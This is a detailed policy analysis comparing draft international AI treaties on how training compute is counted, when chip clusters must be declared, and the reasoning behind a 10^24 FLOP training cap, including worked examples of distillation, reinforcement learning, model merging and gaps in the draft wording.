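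The counted operations also include large hyperparameter searches that update the parameters. Hyperparameters are settings a developer chooses, such as how far to shift the weights at each step. To find good settings, a developer may train many copies of a model with different ones and keep the best copy. Suppose each of 40 copies takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP. On the natural reading, the search is a single process, so it counts as 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and is illegal. The Frontier Model Forum would count only the copy that is kept, at 3 × 10^22 FLOP, because information from discarded versions is not explicitly part of the final model. That reason is weak for a search, because the purpose of a search is to learn from the discarded copies. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes the Forum as representing industry interests and proposes counting all the computing a project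 uses.

Miotti applies his thresholds to AI systems, according to "the compute required to develop" them, and doesn't define a training run. This has the advantage of counting all stages of development toward one total. It also means that states would have to prohibit the possession and use of existing systems above the threshold, whereas Scher and colleagues let people keep using old models of any size. The word "required" is a problem, though, because a developer that wastes half of a run through a software fault will say that half wasn't required.

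The MIRI text divides training into two kinds. Pre-training is the initial optimisation on large datasets, before any adaptation to a particular task or field. Post-training is any run after that, and it has a cap one-tenth as high. Any training of a model created before the agreement enters into force also counts as post-training. The text includes this rule because 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of them are free to download, so a treaty can't recall them, but it can limit how much anyone changes them.

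The rule is oddly stricter on unfinished training than on new training. A developer with a half-trained model on the day the agreement takes effect could add only 10^23 FLOP, even to continue the same training, while a competitor starting from random weights could use 10^24 FLOP.

It is also unclear whether the lower cap applies to post-training new models. The article prohibits "any post-training run" above it, but the commentary says the cap is meant for models older than the agreement. A developer could use up to 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning for a new model if the commentary is followed, but only 10^23 if the article is.

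### Counting a model's causal history

Aguirre's rule is much wider. As Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set it out, the count starts from something a model has produced and works backwards:

1. Take an output of the model.
2. Include every digital computation whose result could have changed that output. Anyone who wants to leave out an earlier computation needs a clear reason to think it made no difference.
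3. This brings in the computing used to run the model, to train it, and to prepare its data and other inputs.
4. If another AI model produced any of those inputs, do the same for that model, including its training.
5. Stop wherever a human has made a significant change to the input.

Aguirre calls the result the compute causal graph. The part that lies behind the trained model itself is its Training Compute, and the training cap applies to that figure. (His cap on the rate of computing uses the same graph.)

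For a model trained only on text that people wrote, the limit counts operations in the usual way. The total for a fine-tuned model includes the computing used to train its base model, fine-tune it and prepare the new data. If a developer trains several models and a person discards all but one, the computing used for the discarded models doesn't count. This exception seems to depend on a person making the choice. In an automated search, the results of the rejected copies determine which copy is kept, so their computing counts too.

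The rule closes many loopholes, but its stopping point, "a significant change", is vague. If somebody posts an unedited GPT-4 article online and a developer later trains a model on a copy of the web that includes it, the graph runs back through the article to GPT-4's own training, which adds about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A recent copy of the web will contain the output of many such models. Likewise, if an AI model wrote part of the training program and nobody changed it much, that model's training counts too.

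Aguirre can tolerate some of this because his cap is 10^27 operations, about fifty times the computing used to train GPT-4. In a treaty with a cap of 10^24, the same rule would ban nearly every model trained on recent web text, however small.

The forum proposal mentioned above also counts a computation's causal history, including base models and any models that generated training data. The developer can stop tracing once every input is either random numbers or material that provably existed before September 2021. This condition is far easier to check than whether a human made a significant change. However, a model that meets it contains no information about the world after 2021, and a developer who wants to use newer text must account for where it came from. A treaty might combine the two rules by exempting old text based on its date and tracing the history of newer data only where the developer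 generated it or bought it from somebody who did.

Even so, a wide rule is harder to verify. Computing was attractive to limit partly because an inspector can measure how hard the chips in a data centre are working, but a wide rule also depends on which model, if any, wrote a file, and an inspector can't measure that.

European regulators have chosen something in between. The European Commission (2025) covers training compute in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025), developers must count the computing that contributes directly to updates of a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data written by a model). Erben and colleagues recommend a similar rule, which counts all such computing unless a specific exclusion applies. They acknowledge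 that such advice dates quickly, and write that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

### The definitions applied to four models

The examples below all use 16-bit arithmetic, and the figures for Miotti assume that every operation counts once. The new models all come after the agreement takes effect.

| Example | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
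| Small model trained on a large model's outputs | 9.6 × 10^22, or 3.8 × 10^23 with the outputs | Unclear: 9.6 × 10^22 to 5.4 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training followed by five more runs | Six separate counts, the largest 9 × 10^23 | 1.35 × 10^24 | 1.35 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, not including the base model | 4.6 × 10^23, or 4.2 × 10^22 if split into two steps | Probably 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
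| Two merged models with the same base | Three separate counts, the largest 9 × 10^23 | Probably 1.08 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^24 |

### A small model trained on a large model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". This can take little computing. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the computing.

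Suppose the teacher is the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example, which took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The student has 8 billion weights and is trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating or scoring those tokens with the teacher takes another 2 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost three times as much as the student's training.

Scher and colleagues clearly count the student's training. Nothing in their text adds the teacher's training, which was a separate run. The teacher's outputs are a borderline case, because producing them changes no weights but may be part of a process that does. Research papers also disagree about whether to count this work. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* includes the teacher's passes over the data in the compute for the run, but not the teacher's original training. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*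 (2026) describes two conventions, one of which leaves out the teacher's work if the developer has calculated and stored the outputs in advance. By that convention, an update for which the student generates new text takes about 3.6 times as much compute as one that uses stored outputs. Under a treaty with the same convention, a developer could lower the official count by storing the teacher's outputs before training the student.

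The MIRI text also allows more compute for distillation than for fine-tuning. A developer may use up to 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune a model that predates the agreement, but up to 10^24 to distill it into a new model, because the new model does not predate the agreement. This must be an oversight. Inspectors might catch such a run, since they must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP and check that it uses only permitted techniques, and the draft's list of AI methods includes data generation. That protection would depend on the inspectors' judgement rather than on the limit.

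Aguirre adds everything together and gets 5.4 × 10^24. European practice is similar. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a distilled model's total includes the computing used for the original. This can overstate what the student has learned, because all 5 × 10^24 counts toward its total even if it sees only a thousand sentences from the teacher. For a safety limit, overstating seems better than understating, at least where the teacher supplied a large share of the data. Leaving out the teacher's training is usually a bigger error than leaving out the computing used to generate its outputs. Epoch AI estimates that synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4 model, which it calls a relatively extreme case.

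### A model trained in stages

A developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, then improves it in five post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. The total is 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP.

Each of the six runs is within Scher and colleagues' limits, and no clause in their text requires adding them up. The developer does have to report all six, and inspectors could refuse the later ones. But runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report or approval, so a hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 would add 9 × 10^23 FLOP of training to an old model, nine times the post-training cap, without anyone being notified. The draft also restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds, but training a model a little at a time takes no research. An inspector could argue that a hundred planned steps are really one process, but the text should state that explicitly.

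Miotti and Aguirre both count 1.35 × 10^24 operations because they keep the count per model. This also covers the common case where one company trains the base model and another improves it. Some existing records would need adjusting before an inspector could use them. Epoch AI's database, for example, includes the pre-training of the base in a model's total but lists fine-tuning in a separate column.

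### Reinforcement learning in which most attempts fail

Each attempt that a model makes during reinforcement learning uses 2 operations per weight per token, and learning from it uses 6. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) points out that if the model needs R attempts to find one correct solution to a hard problem, the attempts take 2R operations per weight per token of solution, which is more than the learning takes once R passes 3.

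Suppose the 70-billion-weight model succeeds once in every 30 attempts, and the developer trains it on 100 billion tokens of successful attempts. Learning from those tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating all the attempts, including the failed ones, takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, ten times as much.

Scher and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a kind of training run. The attempts are an essential part of reinforcement learning, so all 4.6 × 10^23 operations should count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also includes the attempts in its total, along with the updates and the checks against a reference copy of the model. For supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from ready-made examples, it counts only the tokens the model trains on.

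The developer could do the work in two steps. First the model produces all its attempts, which is just inference. The developer saves the correct ones and, a week later, fine-tunes the model on them. This uses the same amount of arithmetic, although the model no longer improves between attempts. The official count could drop from 4.6 × 10^23 to 4.2 × 10^22 operations, which would take an old model from above the post-training cap to well below it.

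This matters because reinforcement learning is so effective. Epoch AI reports that it raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth of the computing used to pre-train its base model, DeepSeek-V3. A fifth is roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times MIRI's post-training cap.

Epoch AI notes that current rules also leave out the computing used to build reward models, the separate models that grade the attempts. Under the MIRI text, training a reward model would count as a separate run with its own limit. Aguirre would add that computing to the total, since a different grade could have led to a different model. If the developer grades computer programs by running them, Aguirre's graph also includes the computing used to run them, although little of it may be floating-point arithmetic.

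### Two models merged into one

Developers sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights, which works best when both come from the same base model. For example, a developer could pre-train a base model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, use 9 × 10^22 FLOP to make one copy better at mathematics and another 9 × 10^22 FLOP to make a second copy better at programming, then average the two copies.

A single averaging step is neither search nor learning, so it probably isn't a training run under Scher and colleagues' definition. Trying many mixtures and keeping the best would be a search, but would take very little compute. Either way, no run exceeds a limit. Miotti's wording seems to include all three runs, since the developer needed them to make the merged model, for a total of 1.08 × 10^24. Aguirre's graph gives the same figure. The graph is a set of computations, so the shared base appears in it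 only once. An inspector who added the two parents' totals would count the base twice and get 1.98 × 10^24 by mistake.

When a developer combines models and then trains the result further, the Frontier Model Forum treats it as one model and counts all of the computing toward it. It treats models that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter, as separate models. A model made by simply averaging others, with no further training, fits neither case.

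Averaging two models of this size takes around 10^11 operations, which a laptop could do in minutes, so monitoring the chips in a data centre would not reveal it. To find out how much computing went into a merged model, an inspector would need records of where its weights came from.

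## How large a chip cluster may be before it must be declared

An inspector can count the operations in a training run only after finding the chips that perform it. Scher and colleagues therefore require states to declare every "covered chip cluster", a group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. Owners may keep smaller groups without inspection. Other drafts set their computing limits in FLOP/s, at roughly 6 to 6,000 times the capacity Scher and colleagues allow.

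### What counts as one cluster

Chips count together if they meet any one of these conditions:

- they are physically in the same place
- the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s)
- their owners have networked them to work on a task together

Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so an ordinary broadband line shouldn't turn two people's computers into a cluster. The condition about shared work covers owners who cooperate over slow connections. Whether it applies depends on what the chips are doing, which is hard to find out without monitoring.

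The table applies the rule to some real hardware, using the conversions given earlier.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Memory, GB | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers in one room | 16 | 1,280 | No, exactly at the limit |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building | 24 | 1,920 | Yes |
| Seven B200s | 15.9 | 1,260 | No |
| One eight-chip B200 server | 18.2 | 1,440 | Yes |
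| 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards in one room | 16.1 | 1,216 | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (384 Ascend 910Cs) | 292 | 49,152 | Yes |
| Ten H100s in each of two cities, doing separate work | 10 and 10 | 800 and 800 | No |
| The same twenty H100s, training one model together | 20 | 1,600 | Yes |

A cluster of H100s in eight-chip servers must be declared once it includes a third server. Even a single eight-chip server of B200s must be declared.

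The wording doesn't cover a capacity of exactly 16 H100-equivalents, which is what two standard H100 servers provide. Article II covers clusters "greater than" 16, while Article V lets owners keep chips with a capacity "less than" 16.

A larger problem is that chips in the same place count together even if no cable connects them and they belong to different people. Scher and colleagues give three servers "residing in the same building" as an example, so a building is presumably one place. This makes sense for a commercial data centre, where fifty tenants might each have four H100s and somebody could connect them all in an afternoon. But gaming cards count as AI chips if an owner can repurpose them. An apartment block where 38 residents each own an RTX 5090 would then be a covered cluster, and so would a shop with 38 boxed cards. Counting only chips under common control, with a separate rule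 for shared data centres, would avoid this.

Adding up the bandwidth also gives odd results. Thirty-eight strangers in different houses, each with an RTX 5090 and a 1 Gbit/s connection, have 38 Gbit/s in total. Scher and colleagues surely mean to count only connections within one group of cooperating servers, but the definition doesn't say so.

### What declaration involves

Each state has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state must update it at least every 90 days. (Scher and colleagues also consider staged deadlines, with the largest data centres going first.)

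Anyone who wants to move chips needs approval from the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement day to day. The state has to give 14 days' notice, and inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the state can move the chips first and report the move as soon as practicable. Broken chips count as working until the agency certifies their destruction, which stops an owner from writing off good chips as scrap.

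A declared facility must accept continuous monitoring of how its chips are used. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If these methods can't give enough assurance that the chips are not doing prohibited work, the operator must switch the chips off.

Owners keep legal title to their chips, and a large data centre can stay where it is. A small cluster may have to move into a larger data centre, where the owner would use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, since cloud customers already use chips remotely. Still, a company with 20 H100s in its office would probably have to give up physical possession of them as well as declare them.

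The company couldn't avoid declaring the chips by splitting them into two groups of ten, because the draft forbids dividing a cluster for that purpose. It also forbids rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. A different company that had always kept ten H100s in each of two cities, for unrelated work, would not have to declare them.

The rules for loose chips are less clear. Article V requires notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips", which read literally includes the sale of one second-hand gaming card. The commentary describes a much milder rule: states make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent but don't have to register every chip. Scher and colleagues expect few loose H100s to remain once states have catalogued the clusters, and they rely on whistleblowers to report new ones. Only the milder rule seems workable, and the article should be rewritten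 to match it.

### From eight chips to sixteen

The number started as eight. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that international monitoring might begin above eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip to which both the H100 and gaming cards belong.)

They defend the limit of eight H100s in an answer to a reader's question on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so a limit that was too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects. If the limit were too high, they believe, everyone would die. They therefore see little point in working out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky. This argument supports choosing a low number, but it would support four or twenty about as well as eight.

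The treaty on the same website raised the threshold to 16 H100-equivalents. A footnote to its Article II says this is twice the "clearly-safe limit" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and "likely still safe for some time yet", but gives no reason for the doubling. Scher and colleagues kept 16 in the November agreement, but they write that the agency might have to lower it back to eight.

Yudkowsky and Soares write about making it illegal for individuals to own more than eight *unmonitored* H100s. Some critics described this as a ban on owning more than eight GPUs. Defenders called that a straw man because the proposal was for monitoring to start at that point, and the wording supports them. However, if monitoring means moving a small owner's chips to a data centre elsewhere, the critics have a point too.

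The word "GPU" added to the confusion, since most people who own one use it for games. The book's online supplement had compared the H100 with the ordinary processors in consumer computers, which are tens to thousands of times slower at AI work. Critics replied that the fair comparison was with gaming cards, whose owners would reach the limit first. One contributor to the supplement agreed, and guessed that an H100 was less than ten times as good as the top consumer cards. The contributor expected the treaty to cover the desktop cards that NVIDIA markets for AI, but thought the comparison with ordinary computers still mattered because restricting laptops would be far more costly than restricting top-end cards.

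### How long sixteen chips would take

The main technical reason for 16 is that it fits the training limits. Scher and colleagues want a cluster that is free of inspection to be too slow to break the training cap in any reasonable time. They assume that the owner trains in FP8 and achieves half the chips' top speed, which they call "realistic but optimistic". The cluster's speed is then:

16 chips × 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

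At this speed, an undeclared cluster would take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which runs need approval. Reaching the prohibited total of 10^24 would take a hundred times as long, or two years, which Scher and colleagues call "somewhat impractical".

The time needed depends on the number format. H100s run half as fast in FP16 as in FP8, so they would need four years instead of two. Chips with the same total TPP could perform twice as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP8, and would need only one year. The H100 has no fast circuits for 4-bit numbers, but the B200 does. Seven B200s stay just within both the speed and memory limits, and at half their top FP4 speed they would reach 10^24 operations in 367 days.

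| Format, at equal TPP and 50% of top speed | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| FP8 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| FP4 | 3.7 days | 37 days | 1 year |

This happens because a chip gets no extra H100-equivalents for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long, while the training limit counts each of those operations in full. Each halving of the bit length therefore halves the time an undeclared cluster needs to reach that limit.

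This weakens the argument for 16 but doesn't refute it. Keeping an illegal run going for one year is much more plausible than for two, particularly for a patient government. But the one-year figure assumes that a developer can do nearly all the arithmetic in 4 bits without spoiling the model, which is harder than with 8 bits because of rounding errors. Both figures also assume that the chips run at half their top speed, which may be too generous. At 30%, the FP8 run would take 3.3 years and the FP4 run 1.7.

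The number of chips an owner may keep undeclared also depends on how an H100-equivalent is defined. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents by its 16-bit speed, so a limit based on speed alone would allow six of them. Running in FP4, six could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 260 days. The memory test reduces the number allowed to four, which would take more than a year. The longer time is a helpful side effect of the test, which Scher and colleagues added to prevent distributed training.

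Memory would not prevent the two-year run itself. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens takes just over 10^24 FLOP. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, the training needs about 1,120 GB of memory, which fits in sixteen H100s.

Scher and colleagues don't mention post-training in their timing, and this is the weakest part of their argument. Their cap on further training of existing models is 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100s would reach in 73 days in FP8. Reinforcement learning would take longer, because much of the time goes to generating attempts, and chips usually run well below half their top speed during generation. But even at a third of the assumed speed, the run would finish in about seven months, so a threshold of 16 chips is too high if the post-training cap is important.

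Other readers of the agreement thought a limit of 16 was too low. One calculated that sixteen H100s would need almost 2,000 years to perform 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the largest training run at the time. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested allowing about 64 H100s. One of the drafters replied that the difference came mostly from the agreement's cap of 10^24 operations, which is 500 times lower than the run in the reader's calculation, and that FP8 was the better assumption. They disagreed mainly about how large a run has to be before it is dangerous. A cap of 10^24 leads to a limit in the tens of chips or lower.

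Better training methods would lower the limit further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year, so the largest acceptable undeclared cluster would have to shrink at the same rate. Sixteen H100-equivalents would become about five after one year and two after the next. After three years the limit would be below a single H100, and soon afterwards it would approach the power of ordinary consumer computers. The agency could not keep lowering the limit for long, which is one reason Scher and colleagues give for restricting research into AI methods.

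### The cost to hobbyists

Scher and colleagues also chose 16 to avoid affecting ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues write that nobody would exceed the threshold by accident by having "a few old gaming consoles laying around".

Somebody could reach the limit of 16 H100-equivalents for much less than $500,000. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s exceed it, and they cost $76,000 at their launch price. Hardly any hobbyist owns that many, but a small animation studio or a university department might well do so without any interest in training large models. The rule therefore looks harmless for hobbyists but would be a real burden for small organisations. The draft's exceptions cover kinds of training run and don't excuse anyone from declaring chips.

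A similar argument took place in July 2026 over Plan A, a separate proposal for the United States and China to track AI chips and slow AI development together. Critics said the plan would require a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replied that chip factories, data centres and large customers would have to register, much as makers and sellers of controlled medicines do, and that owners of phones and laptops would notice little. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device doesn't contain one. By Plan A's estimate, training a single frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

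The point about laptops also applies to the MIRI draft, but the rest of the reply applies less well. Plan A is concerned with frontier models, which take far more compute to train than the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten also argues that a user would struggle to match one H100 even with hundreds of smaller chips, because of delays and limited memory. That may be true of phone chips, but under the MIRI formula two or three top gaming cards are enough to match an H100.

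### Speed limits in the other drafts

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay give their limits in FLOP/s. The table converts them into H100s at the chip's top speed. Aguirre uses 16-bit operations as his baseline. Koopmanschap and Barten, who report the figures for *A Narrow Path*, don't give a number format, so the FP8 column shows how much the format affects the conversion.

| Draft | Limit | H100s in FP16 | H100s in FP8 | What happens above it |
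|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 50 | Licence required |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 500 | Reporting; regular remote permission for the hardware |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 5,000 | Prohibited |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 50,000 | Prohibited for a single model's inference |

Aguirre's lower limit applies to chips in a cluster with fast links that can reach 10^18 FLOP/s. These chips must regularly obtain permission from a remote "governor", which receives data about their activity and requests for more computation. Under the MIRI approach, inspectors go to the chips instead. The governor system needs suitable features in the chips or their software, and Aguirre expects a robust version to require new generations of hardware.

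Aguirre's upper limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to the computing behind one model's series of outputs, divided by the time taken to produce them. He aims to restrict how fast a powerful system can think and act. The limit does not cap the size of a data centre, so one with 200,000 H100s could serve millions of unrelated users without breaking the rule. For the 70-billion-weight model used as an example earlier, each token takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, so the limit allows around 700 million tokens per second. A single conversation uses far less than that, but a huge team of AI agents that keep reading one another's work might come close, because Aguirre counts all the computing that could have affected an output.

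Two other documents use 10^20 FLOP/s. The Al Ramiah white paper gives it as an example, and Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the 2023 US executive order, which required reports on single data centres with that capacity and 100 Gbit/s networking. That capacity equals roughly 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times the size of the cluster that Scher and colleagues want declared. Fenwick warned that developers were learning to train models across several sites with slower connections, which could keep each site below the reporting threshold.

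MIRI's threshold is by far the strictest of these in the number of chips, but the most permissive relative to the cap it is meant to protect. Running at half speed, a cluster just below the 10^17 FLOP/s threshold in *A Narrow Path* would need about 630 years to break that paper's cap of 10^27 FLOP. A cluster just below Aguirre's threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would need 63 years to break the same cap. Sixteen H100s in FP16 would break MIRI's cap in four years. MIRI's cap is a thousand times lower than the other two, but its threshold is only about 6 times lower than the one in *A Narrow Path* and 60 times lower than Aguirre's. To match Aguirre's margin of safety, Scher and colleagues would have to require the declaration of anything larger than a single H100.

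### Finding small clusters

One reason Scher and colleagues didn't set a lower threshold is that small clusters are hard to find. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, expect real difficulty below 100, and describe finding clusters of 16 as "likely to be challenging".

Koopmanschap and Barten reach similar conclusions from the physical evidence. A site with 10,000 H100s is detectable because of its large cooling plant, which smaller sites lack. A site with 1,000 uses air-cooled equipment of the kind found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 draws about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, of which the United States has millions. At the same power per chip, 16 H100s would draw around 16 kilowatts, about as much as two electric showers.

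A small site also has fewer employees who might reveal it and leaves fewer permits and sales records. Intercepting communications helps little at any size, because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

Clusters are harder to detect when their owners deliberately hide them, for example by generating electricity on site to keep it off the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but they don't think inspectors could fully rule out a hidden one. They base their figure of 10,000 chips for reliable detection on the one satellite-image classifier mentioned earlier. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but nobody outside them knows by how much.

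MIRI acknowledges that a cluster of 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable" and says it chose not to give ease of monitoring much weight. It relies more on the time a run would take, since a 730-day run would be longer than any before it and somebody might notice it.

That may work against a company with nervous employees, but it is less reassuring against a government, which has no reason to stop at 16 chips once it has decided to cheat. With about 120 hidden H100s training in FP8, a government could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and satellites would be hardly more likely to spot 120 chips than 16. For physical detection, a threshold of 16 chips is therefore little better than one of 100 or 200. The lower threshold is more useful to informants and to anyone checking sales records. Under it, a technician who sees thirty undeclared H100s in a basement knows that they are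 illegal without having to find out what they are computing.

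## Training caps of 10^24 operations

The size at which a cluster must be declared depends on the training cap. Miotti sets that cap at 10^24 FLOP, as do Scher and colleagues, but they combine it with different lower limits. The table lists the rules and gives, for a run of each size, the rough cost of renting chips and the rough amount of text on which a developer could train a small model with 8 billion weights.

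| FLOP | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Chip rental | Text for an 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Safety regulation begins | No rule | $1,000 | 21 billion tokens |
| 10^22 | Regulated | Reporting, approval and monitoring begin | $10,000 | 210 billion tokens |
| 10^23 | Regulated | Cap on further training of old models | $100,000 | 2.1 trillion tokens |
| 10^24 | Cap on development, possession and use | Cap on new training | $1 million | 21 trillion tokens |

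Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that renting chips for a training run at the cap would cost about a million dollars. They use the cloud company CoreWeave's October 2025 prices for B200s and assume that the chips run in FP8 at half their top speed. One B200 would need about 123,000 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a million dollars works out to roughly $8 an hour. Staff, data and failed experiments would cost extra. Even so, a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could afford a run at the cap. The largest run of 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would cost around $500 million at the same rate.

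### The 2023 treaty

Miotti gives no reason for either number. The paper's introduction argues for having a cap, citing 2023 testimony by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that systems able to help people make biological weapons would probably arrive within two or three years. That argument would support a cap of 10^23 or 10^25 just as well.

The cap was strict even for its time. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which took about twenty times as much computing to train. The treaty also bans possessing existing systems above the cap, so OpenAI would have had to delete GPT-4, and other countries would have had to trust that no copy remained. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted a model. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips.

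The lower limit, 10^21 FLOP, is even harder to defend. Anyone "developing or using" a system above it would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. A server with eight H100s can reach this limit in about three days. The rule would also cover someone who runs a small free model on a laptop, because it applies to users as well as developers.

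### The monitored band in the MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues start regulating at a level ten times higher, 10^22 FLOP. They argue that hobbyists would not reach this level by accident and that models trained at this scale have so far seemed harmless. They also say that monitoring larger runs would let the agency see whether training methods were improving despite the restrictions on research.

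For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must show the agency all the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China must be at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. The treaty that accompanies the book is much less strict, because it counts 30 days of silence as approval. The inspectors also check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist. Once training begins, the agency can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if the model's abilities look worrying.

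The agreement creates a presumption that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims to create superintelligence. A company that used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP on a weather model without permission would fall under that presumption, and the agreement lets states respond to attempts at superintelligence with sanctions or, as a last resort, military force. These consequences make the ambiguities in how the draft counts operations more important.

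### MIRI's argument for a low cap

MIRI published its reasoning for the numbers separately. In outline, the argument is:

1. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a dangerous system.
2. A cap that is too high would do far more harm than a cap that is too low.
3. Existing models are not yet dangerous, but they may be close to some dangerous capabilities.
4. Training methods will improve before an agreement takes effect, so 10^24 FLOP will produce a more capable model than it does today.
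5. The cap should therefore lie below the computing used to train the best existing models.

MIRI calls the resulting thresholds "our current best guess".

### The parts that rest on evidence

There is good evidence that nobody can say how much computing is dangerous. The field's main forecasting tool is the scaling law. Researchers train models with increasing amounts of computing, measure how badly each predicts unseen text (the cross-entropy loss), and fit a curve that predicts the loss of a much larger model fairly well.

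A negotiator can't tell from a loss figure whether a model can design a pathogen. MIRI mentions two ways to connect loss to capability: estimating how hard it would be to tell the model's text from a person's, and relating loss, or the amount of computing itself, to benchmark scores. The second method works only if the benchmark reflects what the model can do in the real world, and such benchmarks are notoriously hard to design. Scaling laws also depend on training methods and data staying the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI suggests that forecasts might become reliable once a halt had stopped that improvement. If so, the parties might have a better basis for setting the cap a few years into the agreement than at the start.

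The claim that methods will improve before entry into force also has solid support. MIRI relies on the estimate of a threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, and says that newer data suggests a faster trend. In 2025 it imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. The earlier of those dates has arrived without an agreement, but the draft is still under discussion. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists the draft, nicknamed "Plan S", as one of two lasting regimes that governments could set up if companies slowed down for a year.

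The evidence that models were close to dangerous capabilities was weaker. MIRI pointed out that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. It also cited anecdotes about AI speeding up work inside those companies, and OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither the companies' uncertainty nor OpenAI's plan showed that models had these capabilities. These were still reasonable warning signs, since a company has little commercial motive to say that its product might help somebody make a weapon.

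### The parts that rest on judgment

The claim that overshooting is worse than undershooting is a value judgment, which MIRI explains with an analogy. If a driver in fog knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is, the right decision is "to slam on the brakes". The analogy works if one accepts that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Someone who puts that risk at one in a thousand, or who thinks developers would see the danger in time, has less reason to support such a strict cap.

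The analogy would also support a cap of 10^23 or 10^22 operations at least as well as one of 10^24. MIRI doesn't go lower because it wants people to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially add to the risk of catastrophe, and a very low cap would waste "a huge amount of value". The 10^24 cap is a compromise between preserving that value and limiting the risk, but MIRI doesn't estimate how much value would be lost or how much risk avoided at any particular level.

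The limits rest on the judgment that nobody could train a superintelligence within them, and MIRI acknowledges that the world "would be taking a gamble" on this. In monitored facilities, developers could use up to 10^24 FLOP with any approved method that existed before the agreement, so those methods must not be good enough to produce a superintelligence with that much computing. Nobody checks the methods used below 10^22 FLOP, so illegal research must also not improve them enough to produce one within that lower limit. Large hidden clusters that ignore both limits would be a further danger.

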